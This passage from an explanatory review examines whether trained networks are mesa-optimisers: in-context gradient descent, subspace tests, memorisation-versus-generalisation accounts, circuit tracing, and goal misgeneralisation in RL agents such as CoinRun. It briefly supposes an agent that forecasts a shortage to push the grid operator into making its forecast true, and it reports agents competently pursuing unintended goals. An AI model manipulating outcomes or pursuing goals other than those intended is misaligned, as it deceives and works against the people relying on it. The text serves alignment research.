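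A second layer can take a second step. The first layer also subtracts from each y the part that w₁ predicts, which leaves errors of 1 and 0.5 on the two examples. The second layer applies the same formula to these errors and adds ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75 to the prediction, for a total of 2.25. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the improving estimate of w is implicit in its activations.

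Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution by training a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and the average of the two sets of weights performed equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together.

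The match was less direct in deeper networks. These did better than plain gradient descent, and the researchers explained the difference with a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for uneven curvature. To match a five-layer network, they had to fit a separate step size and correction for every layer, and a match is less convincing when the comparison algorithm has more settings to adjust. Their simple rescaling was also no longer enough to make the averaged weights work.

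Other researchers proposed different algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses curvature and needs fewer steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) showed that a transformer can calculate the least-squares answer directly when the rule has a single input variable. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, can perform the division this calculation needs. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights mainly used this method, though the paper suggests that networks of the same size may learn different kinds of solver. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gave another direct construction, for attention layers in which each position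 attends only to earlier ones.

### Whether this is mesa-optimisation

The 2022 paper called the trained transformers mesa-optimisers because they fit a model by gradient descent while processing a prompt, although nobody had programmed them to do so. A follow-up by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the claim to networks trained to predict the next element of a sequence. It defined the mesa-objective as the squared error of a linear model on the sequence so far:

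L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s_{t+1} − Φ s_t‖²

where s_t is the observation at time t, and Φ is a table of weights that the network adjusts as it reads. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, later proved that training a one-layer linear network leads to one gradient step on such an objective, under a certain condition on the data.

Whether this meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly we read the word "search". A single gradient step from zero computes one weighted sum and never scores a candidate w. A network with many layers moves through a series of successively better candidates, which is closer to search. The direct calculation, like Gauss-Jordan elimination in Vendrov's exchange with Wentworth, reaches the same answer without going through any wrong ones, so a network can run a learning algorithm without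 searching.

The regression results fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour a general procedure over stored answers, since every training prompt had a new w. But the procedure is also very short, so a bias towards short algorithms would favour it too. We therefore can't tell from success on this task which of the two pressures produced it.

### Optimising a prediction and pursuing a goal

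Even if we count gradient descent in a prompt as mesa-optimisation, it is very different from pursuing a goal in the world. Suppose a regression network forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand by finding the w that best fits pairs of past temperatures and demand. An agent whose goal was to make its forecasts come true might instead forecast a shortage, expecting the grid operator to ration power and so bring demand down to the forecast. Unlike the regression network, the agent would need a model of how its outputs affect the world and a way to compare outputs by those effects.

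The learned optimiser's objective also refers only to the current prompt. The fitted weights exist in the activations and disappear when the prompt ends, so the next prompt starts from the initial guess. An agent could use such an optimiser as a component, for example to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, but the agent's goal would have to come from elsewhere. The regression results are therefore relevant to Vendrov's doubt that gradient descent selects for inner search, but they provide little evidence that models acquire goals of their own.

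These findings are also about small networks. A sceptical forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, interpreted the 2022 abstract as promising an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples. But von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

### Testing inputs in new directions

In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) devised a test for least squares that doesn't require reading a network's weights. Least squares treats all directions of the input space alike, so if a transformer trained on inputs that vary in only some directions learns to run it, the transformer should also succeed on inputs that vary in other directions.

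Each prompt had 40 examples, and each input had 20 numbers. The researchers drew the inputs at random and projected them onto a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, so the inputs could vary in only 10 directions. The weights w could still point in any direction in the full 20-dimensional space. After training a 12-layer transformer on these prompts, the researchers tested it on inputs from the training subspace, the orthogonal subspace (the ten directions at right angles to it) and the full space.

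Least squares worked on inputs from the training subspace, the orthogonal subspace and the full space, as soon as the examples covered every direction in which the inputs varied. The transformer did well in the training subspace, but its error was much higher in the other two. When the researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions, the error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share. They got nearly the same results when they restricted w instead of the inputs, and training for three times as long made no appreciable difference.

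The transformer was also less accurate than least squares within the training subspace, by several orders of magnitude once the examples outnumbered the dimensions. Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar inputs. This is weaker evidence than the failure in new directions, because a network could run the right algorithm with imprecise arithmetic. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the error of transformers levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent, and that their transformers struggled to learn precise multiplication. Imprecise arithmetic could explain a small error on familiar inputs, but it is a poor explanation for a much larger error on inputs of the same size in new directions.

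In another test, Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of least squares hardly changed, but the error of transformers trained at a single scale grew rapidly outside that scale. Training at three different scales substantially reduced this growth. The result is evidence against the transformers running least squares, but not against their running a fixed number of gradient steps, since a step size tuned to one scale is wrong for another. The gradient step in the 2022 experiments had failed in the same way.

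*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found a similar weakness in a transformer when the targets in the test prompts had an unfamiliar distribution, which gradient descent should tolerate. A different architecture, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on these prompts, so not all networks trained on least squares have this weakness.

### A signature of familiar prompts

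Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the activations just before the final output and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these varied most. When the prompt came from the training subspace, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same for every such prompt. They call this pattern a spectral signature.

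To measure it, they compared each prompt's two leading directions with the usual pair, fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the results, and marked out the region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. Of the new prompts from the training subspace, 94.45% fell inside this region, which is close to 95% by design, compared with only 19.39% of those from the orthogonal subspace. For a control transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91.48% and 92.9%. The orthogonal inputs therefore disrupt the activations only in a network that has not trained on them.

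Prompts with a clearer signature also tended to have lower error, so the signature could help detect when a network is outside its training distribution. It does not identify the algorithm, because any procedure that fails in new directions could produce the same signature. An intervention that repaired the predictions by restoring the usual directions would be more informative.

### Could the algorithm run on a learned representation?

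A defender of the learning-algorithm account could reply that the network runs least squares on a learned representation of the inputs instead of on the inputs themselves. Von Oswald and colleagues had already described a version of this idea. They proved that if earlier parts of a transformer turn each x into a representation m(x), an attention layer can take a gradient step on the error

(1/2N) Σ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

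and they used this to explain how transformers can fit curves such as sine waves. If m discarded every direction that was absent from training, the network would fail in the orthogonal subspace even if it ran the algorithm perfectly on the information that m kept.

Hill and colleagues tested the simplest form of this defence by running least squares on inputs projected onto the training subspace, with the original labels. In a fully orthogonal prompt, every projected input is zero, so this method always predicts zero. In a blended prompt, the projection keeps part of each input, but the labels also depend on the part it removes. The transformer's errors on blended inputs differed from this method's errors, so the transformer was not simply running least squares on the projected inputs.

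The defence is still possible if m can be more complicated, for example accurate within the training subspace and distorted outside it. But if m can be anything, it can explain any failure, just as a suitable description language can make any function look simple. Testing the defence would require working out m from familiar prompts and then using it to predict the errors in new directions.

In a related setting, a simple projection does predict the errors. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, restricted w, instead of the inputs, to a subspace of r dimensions. They proved that the best linear attention layer for this training takes one gradient step and projects it onto the training subspace. If the test tasks come from a subspace at an angle θ to the training subspace, the expected squared error with unlimited examples is

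r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 0 at 0°, 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the network does no better than one that always answers zero. Given enough examples, a small GPT-2-style transformer had the same errors. This does not prove that the transformer was taking gradient steps, because exact least squares followed by the same projection would also produce them. For the linear layer, though, the algorithm is known, and it is a learned gradient step that fails the subspace test.

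### When in-context learning extends to new tasks

More varied training can remove the failure. When Kwon and colleagues drew each training task from one of two orthogonal subspaces, the network could also solve tasks from the subspaces in between, which it had never seen in training. The learned projection kept every direction in either subspace. They saw the same pattern when a transformer learned curves. It failed on mixtures of cosine functions when trained only on multiples of a single one, but could handle any mixture of three after training on each separately.

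In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of training tasks continuously. They used weight vectors of length one, which lie on a sphere, and trained each transformer on a cap around a fixed point. Networks trained on caps that extended less than about 120° from the centre did well only inside the cap. Given few examples, the more specialised ones beat least squares there, because they had learned roughly where the weight vector would be. Networks trained on larger caps did almost equally well on tasks from the entire sphere. The transition came at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers, but label noise moved it to about 135°.

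Even a narrow cap contains vectors that span every dimension, so spanning every dimension is not enough for a standard transformer. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the type of change also matters, and that orthogonal tasks are especially hard because they have no similarity to the training tasks as measured by the inner product, the natural measure. Theory can be more exact for linear attention. *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) derives the error for any mismatch between the spreads of training and test tasks.

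A network can also appear to learn a new kind of function while choosing from the kinds it learned in training. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of functions that were absent from its training. The model's performance resembled choosing a familiar kind of function and fitting it to the examples by gradient descent. This would be optimisation restricted to the kinds of functions learned in training.

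The amount of computation a network does on each prompt during training can also affect which algorithm it learns. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes a linear transformer that applies its single layer repeatedly to each prompt. Training with more repetitions moved the network towards a general gradient-descent solver and improved its results out of distribution, even though its error on familiar prompts was already zero. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a network with more time to compute has less need to store answers.

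### What the subspace test can refute

The test can refute a claim that names both an algorithm and the inputs it runs on. For example, the networks that Hill and colleagues trained do not run least squares on their raw inputs. Failing the test doesn't rule out the broader claim that a network runs some learning algorithm, because the projected gradient step is a learning algorithm and it fails too.

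The test also cannot show whether a network searches, because the result depends on which directions the solver uses. A solver that uses all 20 dimensions will succeed in the orthogonal subspace, and one that discards the ten unfamiliar dimensions will output zero there, whether it applies a formula or improves its estimate over many steps. The mesa-optimiser explanation depends on how the solver arrives at its answer, so researchers have to examine the computation itself, as the 2022 work did for a single layer.

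The failure counts against one version of the simplicity-bias explanation. If the simplest fit is the shortest program, the network should have learned ordinary least squares, because a procedure limited to ten randomly chosen directions has to specify those directions. If the simplest fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, simplicity bias may instead predict the failure, since weights that respond to absent directions add to the sum without improving the score. Researchers could check this using the control transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, which also handles prompts from the training subspace. They could compare its sum of squared parameters with that of the restricted network, as Ge and colleagues did with their alternative networks. If the restricted network's sum were consistently smaller, this second version would predict its failure in new directions.

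## Transformers that either memorise tasks or infer them

Each prompt given to the regression networks used new weights, so the networks could not succeed by storing answers. If training instead reuses a fixed set of tasks, a network can either store those tasks and recognise which one a prompt comes from, or learn a procedure that also works on new tasks. These two solutions give different predictions on new tasks, and for simple tasks we can calculate those predictions exactly. Researchers can therefore tell which solution a network has learned, and when.

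### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on D tasks drawn at random from a wider family. In their simplest setting, each task is an urn that holds balls of m colours in fixed proportions. The researchers drew the proportions for D urns, with every possible mixture equally likely, and used the same urns throughout training. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn with replacement from one of the urns. The transformer predicts the next colour from the colours so far.

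A learner that knew the D urns could do no better than the memorising predictor. This works out how likely each urn is to have produced the sequence s, and averages the urns' proportions using those probabilities as weights:

M(k | s) = Σ_d p(d | s) · w_d(k), with p(d | s) ∝ Π_j w_d(j)^(n_j)

Here w_d(k) is the share of colour k in urn d, and n_j is the number of balls of colour j in the sequence. The predictor's Bayesian prior (its probabilities before it sees any balls) gives equal probability to each of the D training urns and zero to any other urn.

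The generalising predictor has a prior over the whole family of urns, so an integral over all possible proportions w replaces the sum:

G(k | s) = ∫ p(w | s) · w(k) dw = (n_k + 1) / (n + m)

where n is the number of balls so far. The integral reduces to a simple count. Add one imaginary ball of each colour to the balls drawn, and predict the resulting proportions.

Suppose training used two urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red. A new sequence has five red balls and five blue. The second urn is about 18 times as likely as the first to have produced it, so the memorising predictor assigns a probability of about 24% to the next ball being red. The generalising predictor assigns 6/12, or 50%, which is much better if the balls came from a new urn that is half red. If the sequence instead has two red balls out of ten, the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight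 on the second urn and assigns 20%, which is exactly right if the balls came from that urn, while the generalising predictor assigns 25%.

To place a trained network h between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance:

d_rel = ½ · [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

where d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The result is 0 if the network predicts exactly as G does and 1 if it predicts exactly as M does. A network that resembled neither could also score 0.5, so the researchers reported the separate distances as well.

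They ran the same comparison on linear regression and on classification. The regression task used D fixed weight vectors, and its generalising predictor is ridge regression. In the classification task, a network can label an item by recalling it from training or by copying the label of a matching item in the prompt. The pattern was the same in all three settings. For a given length of training, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate values of D, networks first came close to the generalising predictor and then moved towards the memorising one, so they got worse at new tasks as training continued.

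Other researchers had already found both effects, but it was unclear why a network would generalise. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, and training never tests the network on other tasks.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating training as if it were a Bayesian learner deciding between M and G. By Bayes' rule, the log of the odds in favour of M is

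log [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)]

The first term is the evidence from the training data. If G's average loss on the training sequences is higher than M's by ΔL, each sequence that an ideal learner sees adds ΔL to this term. Networks use their data less efficiently than an ideal learner, and the gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α, where N is the number of training steps. Summing this curve over N steps gives an effective number of steps of γN^(1−α), so the evidence for M keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

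The second term is the simplicity bias. The prior probability of a predictor Q is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is its Kolmogorov complexity and β adjusts how heavily a transformer penalises complexity. With β = 1 this has the same form as the relation that Mingard and colleagues measured in random networks. Putting the terms together gives

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ln 2 · [K_M(D)^β − K_G^β]

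and the predicted output of the network is a mixture of the two predictors:

σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G, with σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

As in the compression account of Marty and colleagues, more data favours the more complex model. As an invented example, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, the loss gap be 0.02 and the complexity term be 6. After 10,000 steps, the evidence is 100 × 0.02 = 2, so η = −4 and the memorising predictor gets about 2% of the weight. After 90,000 steps, the evidence is 6 and the weights are equal. After 250,000 steps, the evidence is 10 and the memorising predictor gets 98% of the weight.

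Only α, β and γ are free parameters. The researchers measured ΔL by running both predictors on training sequences. To estimate each predictor's complexity, they compressed its code and any tables it needs with four standard file compressors and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs a table of all D tasks, so its file grows with D, while the other predictor's file stays the same size.

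They fitted the three parameters separately for 72 combinations of task and network settings, each with 11 training runs. They used 80% of the combinations of N and D for each fit and the rest for testing. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well without access to their weights. On average, R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 for regression, rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and agreement was 0.92 for classification. The weight σ(η) also had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the relative distance, which they had not used in the fit.

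The measure of complexity is the weakest part, since the size of a compressed Python file is a crude guide to what is hard for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification settings, the files for the memorising and generalising predictors were about the same size, yet networks trained on few items had a strong tendency to memorise. The researchers got a good fit there only after multiplying the code size of the generalising predictor by five. The fitted formula also covers only sequences from the training tasks. The evidence for new tasks is less exact. The networks' errors first approached those of the generalising predictor and later rose, as the account implies.

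The bias was weaker in networks with wider feedforward blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), where the fitted β was smaller and memorising was more common. A complexity penalty estimated from small networks may therefore be too large for bigger ones.

### How long generalisation lasts

Setting η to zero gives the number of steps after which a network switches from generalising to memorising:

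N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memorising predictor longer to describe and usually reduce its advantage in loss. The exponent is also greater than one, so with α = 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in the brackets quadruples the time to switch. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that this time would grow faster than linearly with D.

They tested this on urns, extending training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. As the formula predicted, the time to switch grew faster than linearly, but the last two switches came later than expected. The researchers had to lower the learning rate during training to see the switches, because at a constant rate some networks stopped partway between the two predictors. In regression, lowering the rate worked when its initial warm-up lasted 500 steps but failed when the warm-up lasted 5,000.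 The formula does not explain this sensitivity.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, call this account phenomenological, because it fits a curve to the networks' behaviour without deriving the curve from the data. They studied the same urn task and calculated how much data each predictor requires. To memorise the urns, a learner has to estimate m − 1 proportions for each of D urns. After B balls in total, even the best possible learner has an excess loss of about

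D(m − 1) / 2B

so it must see far more than D × m balls. The generalising rule depends on the counts in a very simple way, and a learner can pick it up from roughly m²/2g balls, where g is the average reduction in loss compared with guessing all colours equally. This number does not depend on D. If there are enough urns, the generalising rule is therefore available first.

With 512 urns and 32 colours, D × m is 16,384, the number of balls in 128 sequences of 128 balls. One-layer transformers followed both predicted scales, with no fitted parameters. In these experiments, the range of dataset sizes in which networks generalise grows only linearly with D. Wurgaft's group found faster growth, but they counted training steps, while Cagnetta and Christensen varied the amount of data and tuned each network to make the best use of it, so the results don't contradict each other. The difference could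 come from the inefficiency that α is meant to capture.

Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising". The predictor stores the urns, not the training sequences, and it works on fresh sequences from those urns. So it also generalises, but only within the training distribution.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) give a rival simplicity account in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They wrote the memorising predictor for regression as a sum of polynomial terms and found that the terms up to degree three nearly add up to the generalising predictor. A learner that acquires low-degree terms first will therefore generalise before it memorises. On this view, a network generalises when it has learned the low-degree terms but not yet the higher ones. They derived the result for kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and so cannot develop specialised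 internal circuits, yet these models also generalised first and memorised later.

The higher-degree terms depend on the finer statistics of the training tasks, so changing those statistics should delay memorisation even if the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, or how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They measured it by the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a perfect bell curve. With an ordinary random set, the networks generalised and then memorised. With the fourth cumulant reduced to 30% of its usual value, memorisation began later, and with the fourth cumulant at zero, it did not begin during the experiment. Polynomial degree is a better measure of simplicity here than file size, because the complexity term in Wurgaft's formula depends mainly on the size of the stored table, which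 has 256 entries in every case, and so does not obviously predict the delay.

### A circuit for each strategy

None of these accounts describes what happens inside a transformer. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined this for tasks slightly more complex than urns. Each task is a Markov chain with ten states, defined by a table of probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on D fixed chains and compared their predictions with those of four strategies. Each strategy either memorises or generalises, and uses the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs.

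Each strategy matched the networks' behaviour in some region of D and training time, and the researchers call each such region an algorithmic phase. All the networks began by generalising from single states. Those trained on few chains then memorised, first from single states and then gradually from pairs. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to generalising from pairs, which is the best strategy for new chains. Those trained on an intermediate number made the same switch but later gradually shifted to memorising.

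To find the circuit behind each phase, Gibson and colleagues recorded the signals between parts of the network. They then ablated one connection at a time, replacing its signal with the average over a batch of sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They also ablated all the apparently unimportant connections together to check that the remaining circuit could largely reproduce the full network's predictions.

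| | Single states | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalises** | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feedforward block turns the frequencies into a prediction | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them |
| **Memorises** | Feedforward blocks use the frequencies and the current state to retrieve a stored chain | The network averages codes for all the pairs into a task vector, which a feedforward block decodes |

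An induction head uses both attention layers. The first copies information about each state to the position after it. The second attends to positions whose preceding state matches the current one. In the sequence A, C, B, A, C, A, the current state is A, and C followed both earlier occurrences of A, so the circuit favours C without needing any stored knowledge of the chain.

The circuit that memorises from pairs also starts by bringing neighbouring states together. A feedforward block turns each pair into a code, the second attention layer averages these codes into a single task vector, and the last feedforward block combines this vector with the current state to predict the next one. To test this causally, the researchers took the task vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted the next state according to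 chain B's table. Simple decoders also identified the chain from the task vector better than they recovered the pair frequencies.

Some of the circuits describe their networks less completely than others. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the pair-memorising circuit needed many more connections to recover the full network's performance, although swapping task vectors still had the same effect.

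The traced circuit averages the pair codes once and decodes the result, rather than searching through its stored tasks. It might seem to search because its outputs match those of the memorising predictor, whose formula scores D candidate tasks by how well they fit the sequence. The task vector does carry information about how probable each stored chain is, so someone with a broad definition of search might count the circuit as a borderline case, but the alternatives are explanations of the data, not actions or plans. The circuit that works on new chains is an induction head, which doesn't score alternatives at all.

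This also limits what the compression argument for mesa-optimisers can establish. In the urn and Markov tasks, the general procedure that replaces a growing table of stored tasks is just counting.

### Predicting an algorithm and finding its mechanism

A trade-off between loss and complexity can predict which algorithm will appear without showing how a network computes it. Wurgaft's formula would give the same answer for any two circuits with the same outputs, and such circuits exist. Gibson and colleagues prevented induction heads from forming by forcing the second attention layer to weight all positions equally. If the network's internal vectors were large enough, the network still went through the usual four phases and used a task vector to generalise to new chains.

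Circuit tracing, conversely, can show that a particular network contains an induction head, but not how many training chains would have led the same network to memorise instead. Gibson and colleagues had to train many networks and interfere with their training to find that out.

### Two thresholds in task diversity

They found the first threshold at about 94 chains. Below it, networks generalised from single states and then went straight to memorising, while above it they formed an induction head. Induction heads took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising took longer as that number increased. Whichever circuit developed first then held back the other.

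This happens because the two circuits share responsibility for the prediction. Gibson and colleagues describe the output as approximately

θ · π_a + (1 − θ) · π_b

where π_a and π_b are the predictions of the two circuits and θ is the first one's share. Gradient descent raises θ if the first circuit currently predicts better. The training signal that improves each circuit is also proportional to its share, so a circuit with 90% of the output gets nine times the weight of one with 10%. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

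Near the threshold, the dominant circuit varied by chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains from the same distribution. Some quickly formed an induction head, others still had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

Two interventions moved the threshold as expected from a race. The researchers first cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size, which slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute. The threshold roughly doubled. Separately, they gave the second feedforward block a label identifying the chain, which made memorising faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The second result is weaker evidence for a race because the label also makes memorising simpler, as the network no longer has to work out which chain it is reading.

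The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, has a different cause. Between the two thresholds, networks generalise and then start to memorise after a delay, which grew roughly in proportion to

1 / (D₂ − D)²

where D₂ is the second threshold. Each time the remaining distance to D₂ halves, the delay becomes four times as long, and beyond D₂ the network should never memorise. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from this curve. A separate extrapolation, from the falling share of chains that networks managed to memorise, gave about 5,000.

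Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a limit on what the network can represent. They built a reduced version of the memorising circuit and varied its parts. Adding a layer to the block that encodes pairs made almost no difference, but removing one from the block that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold tenfold. The network could apparently still distinguish the chains but could no longer retrieve as many probability tables. This is consistent with Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion that memorising is inevitable with enough data, because they make an exception for networks with limited parameters or training.

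### Why the race is path dependence

Wurgaft's formula compares two finished predictors by their loss and complexity. For a given kind of network, it assigns one mixture of the two to each combination of D and N. But near the first threshold, networks with the same D and N ended up with different circuits. If half of them generalise and half memorise, predicting equal weights might match their average but be wrong about each network.

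The slowed induction head is even clearer evidence that the outcome was path-dependent. Cutting one gradient did not change the training tasks, the losses of the finished predictors or the sizes of their files, so ΔL and the two complexities stayed the same. Yet networks trained on some numbers of chains now memorised where they would previously have generalised. Refitting α, β and γ to the new results would only describe this change after it had happened.

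Gibson and colleagues studied how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer with only a handful of parameters. An induction head has two parts, attention to the previous state and matching with the current one, and on a first analysis neither is useful without the other. The researchers found that both parts still start to grow because of faint regularities in the data. For instance, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, so attending to the previous state helps prediction a little. When they removed this regularity, the attention part grew more slowly, as their theory predicted. The regularity affects what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability, because it helps gradient descent start building the circuit, but it doesn't affect how simple or accurate the finished circuit is.

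The path matters less if training continues long enough. Below the second threshold, networks that formed an induction head were expected to memorise eventually, like those that never formed one. A preference based on loss and complexity could therefore correctly predict where training eventually leads but not which network exists when training stops. This may partly reconcile the race with the evidence for low path dependence from small networks that had finished fitting their data.

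## Maze agents: what goal did they learn?

Unlike a transformer that predicts the colour of the next ball, an agent that crosses a maze to reach an object appears to have a goal, and testing it in new mazes can show what that goal is. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), an agent is trained on mazes by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its parameters so that its actions earn more reward. The agent gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so a reward for reaching something red would have given the same results. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the doors or navigate just as reliably to the red objects.

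The inductive biases of training must determine which goal the agent learns, because the rewards cannot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The 2019 paper presented the agent that goes to red objects as a mesa-optimiser with the wrong mesa-objective, but a heuristic policy that steers towards anything red would end up in the same places.

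### Agents that went to the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran real versions of the thought experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, although pursuing either goal earned reward in training.

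An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score has to be compared with what it would get by chance. Langosco's group estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin and found that their agent missed the real one slightly less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a gap that better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain. These agents had at most a very weak interest in the coin.

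Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three kinds of maze:

- An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

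### Why the failures do not identify a mesa-optimiser

Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation is also neutral about mesa-optimisation. It counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and it requires the model to be capable of the intended task. The definition therefore attributes a behavioural objective to the model without requiring the model to represent a goal.

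Shah and colleagues' examples therefore include systems that search and systems that probably don't. In one, an assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the one with the highest score. The intended weights are (−1, −5, −3), but (1, −5, 2) explain the past choices equally well because the customer always chose a non-stop flight. An assistant with the second set of weights will later give higher scores to expensive night flights. The assistant compares candidates using an explicit objective, so it meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser. Another example is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and nothing suggests that it compares candidates.

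Some of the trained agents behaved more like collections of heuristics. Shah's group trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Picking up a shield earned no reward, but a shield destroyed the next monster to attack. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen the monsters disappear during training, and they switched to apples. An agent that understood what shields were for would switch even without this experience, unless it had come to value shields for themselves.

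In the keys task, the game displayed the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them, which was impossible. A policy that moves towards anything that looks like a key would behave this way. A planner with an accurate model of the game would not, but one with a poor model might.

CoinRun allows a more direct test of one kind of search. Training produces an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the actor searched for states that the critic rated highly, it should have stopped at the wall, but it ran through in all 114 cases. This rules out the critic's estimate as the objective of the actor's search, but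 the actor could still have had another objective, such as moving right.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy researchers could read because it was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. The agent consistently reached a goal in the top right corner of a grid containing lava. It had learned only to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid lava. It had no representation of the goal. This task therefore did not require a goal or a search, though a neural network may learn something different.

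Langosco's group also proposed a statistical test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares two probabilities of an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over simple rules d, called devices. The η terms are the prior probabilities of each goal and rule. A path counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. On paths generated by a program, the test gave a 99.99% probability of an agent when the path went straight to the goal's old position, and 6.7% when it wandered at random. However, the devices could use only the kind of square directly ahead, so the alternatives did not include a heuristic policy that uses the whole maze, as a trained network does.

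### A hundred agents and 276 choices

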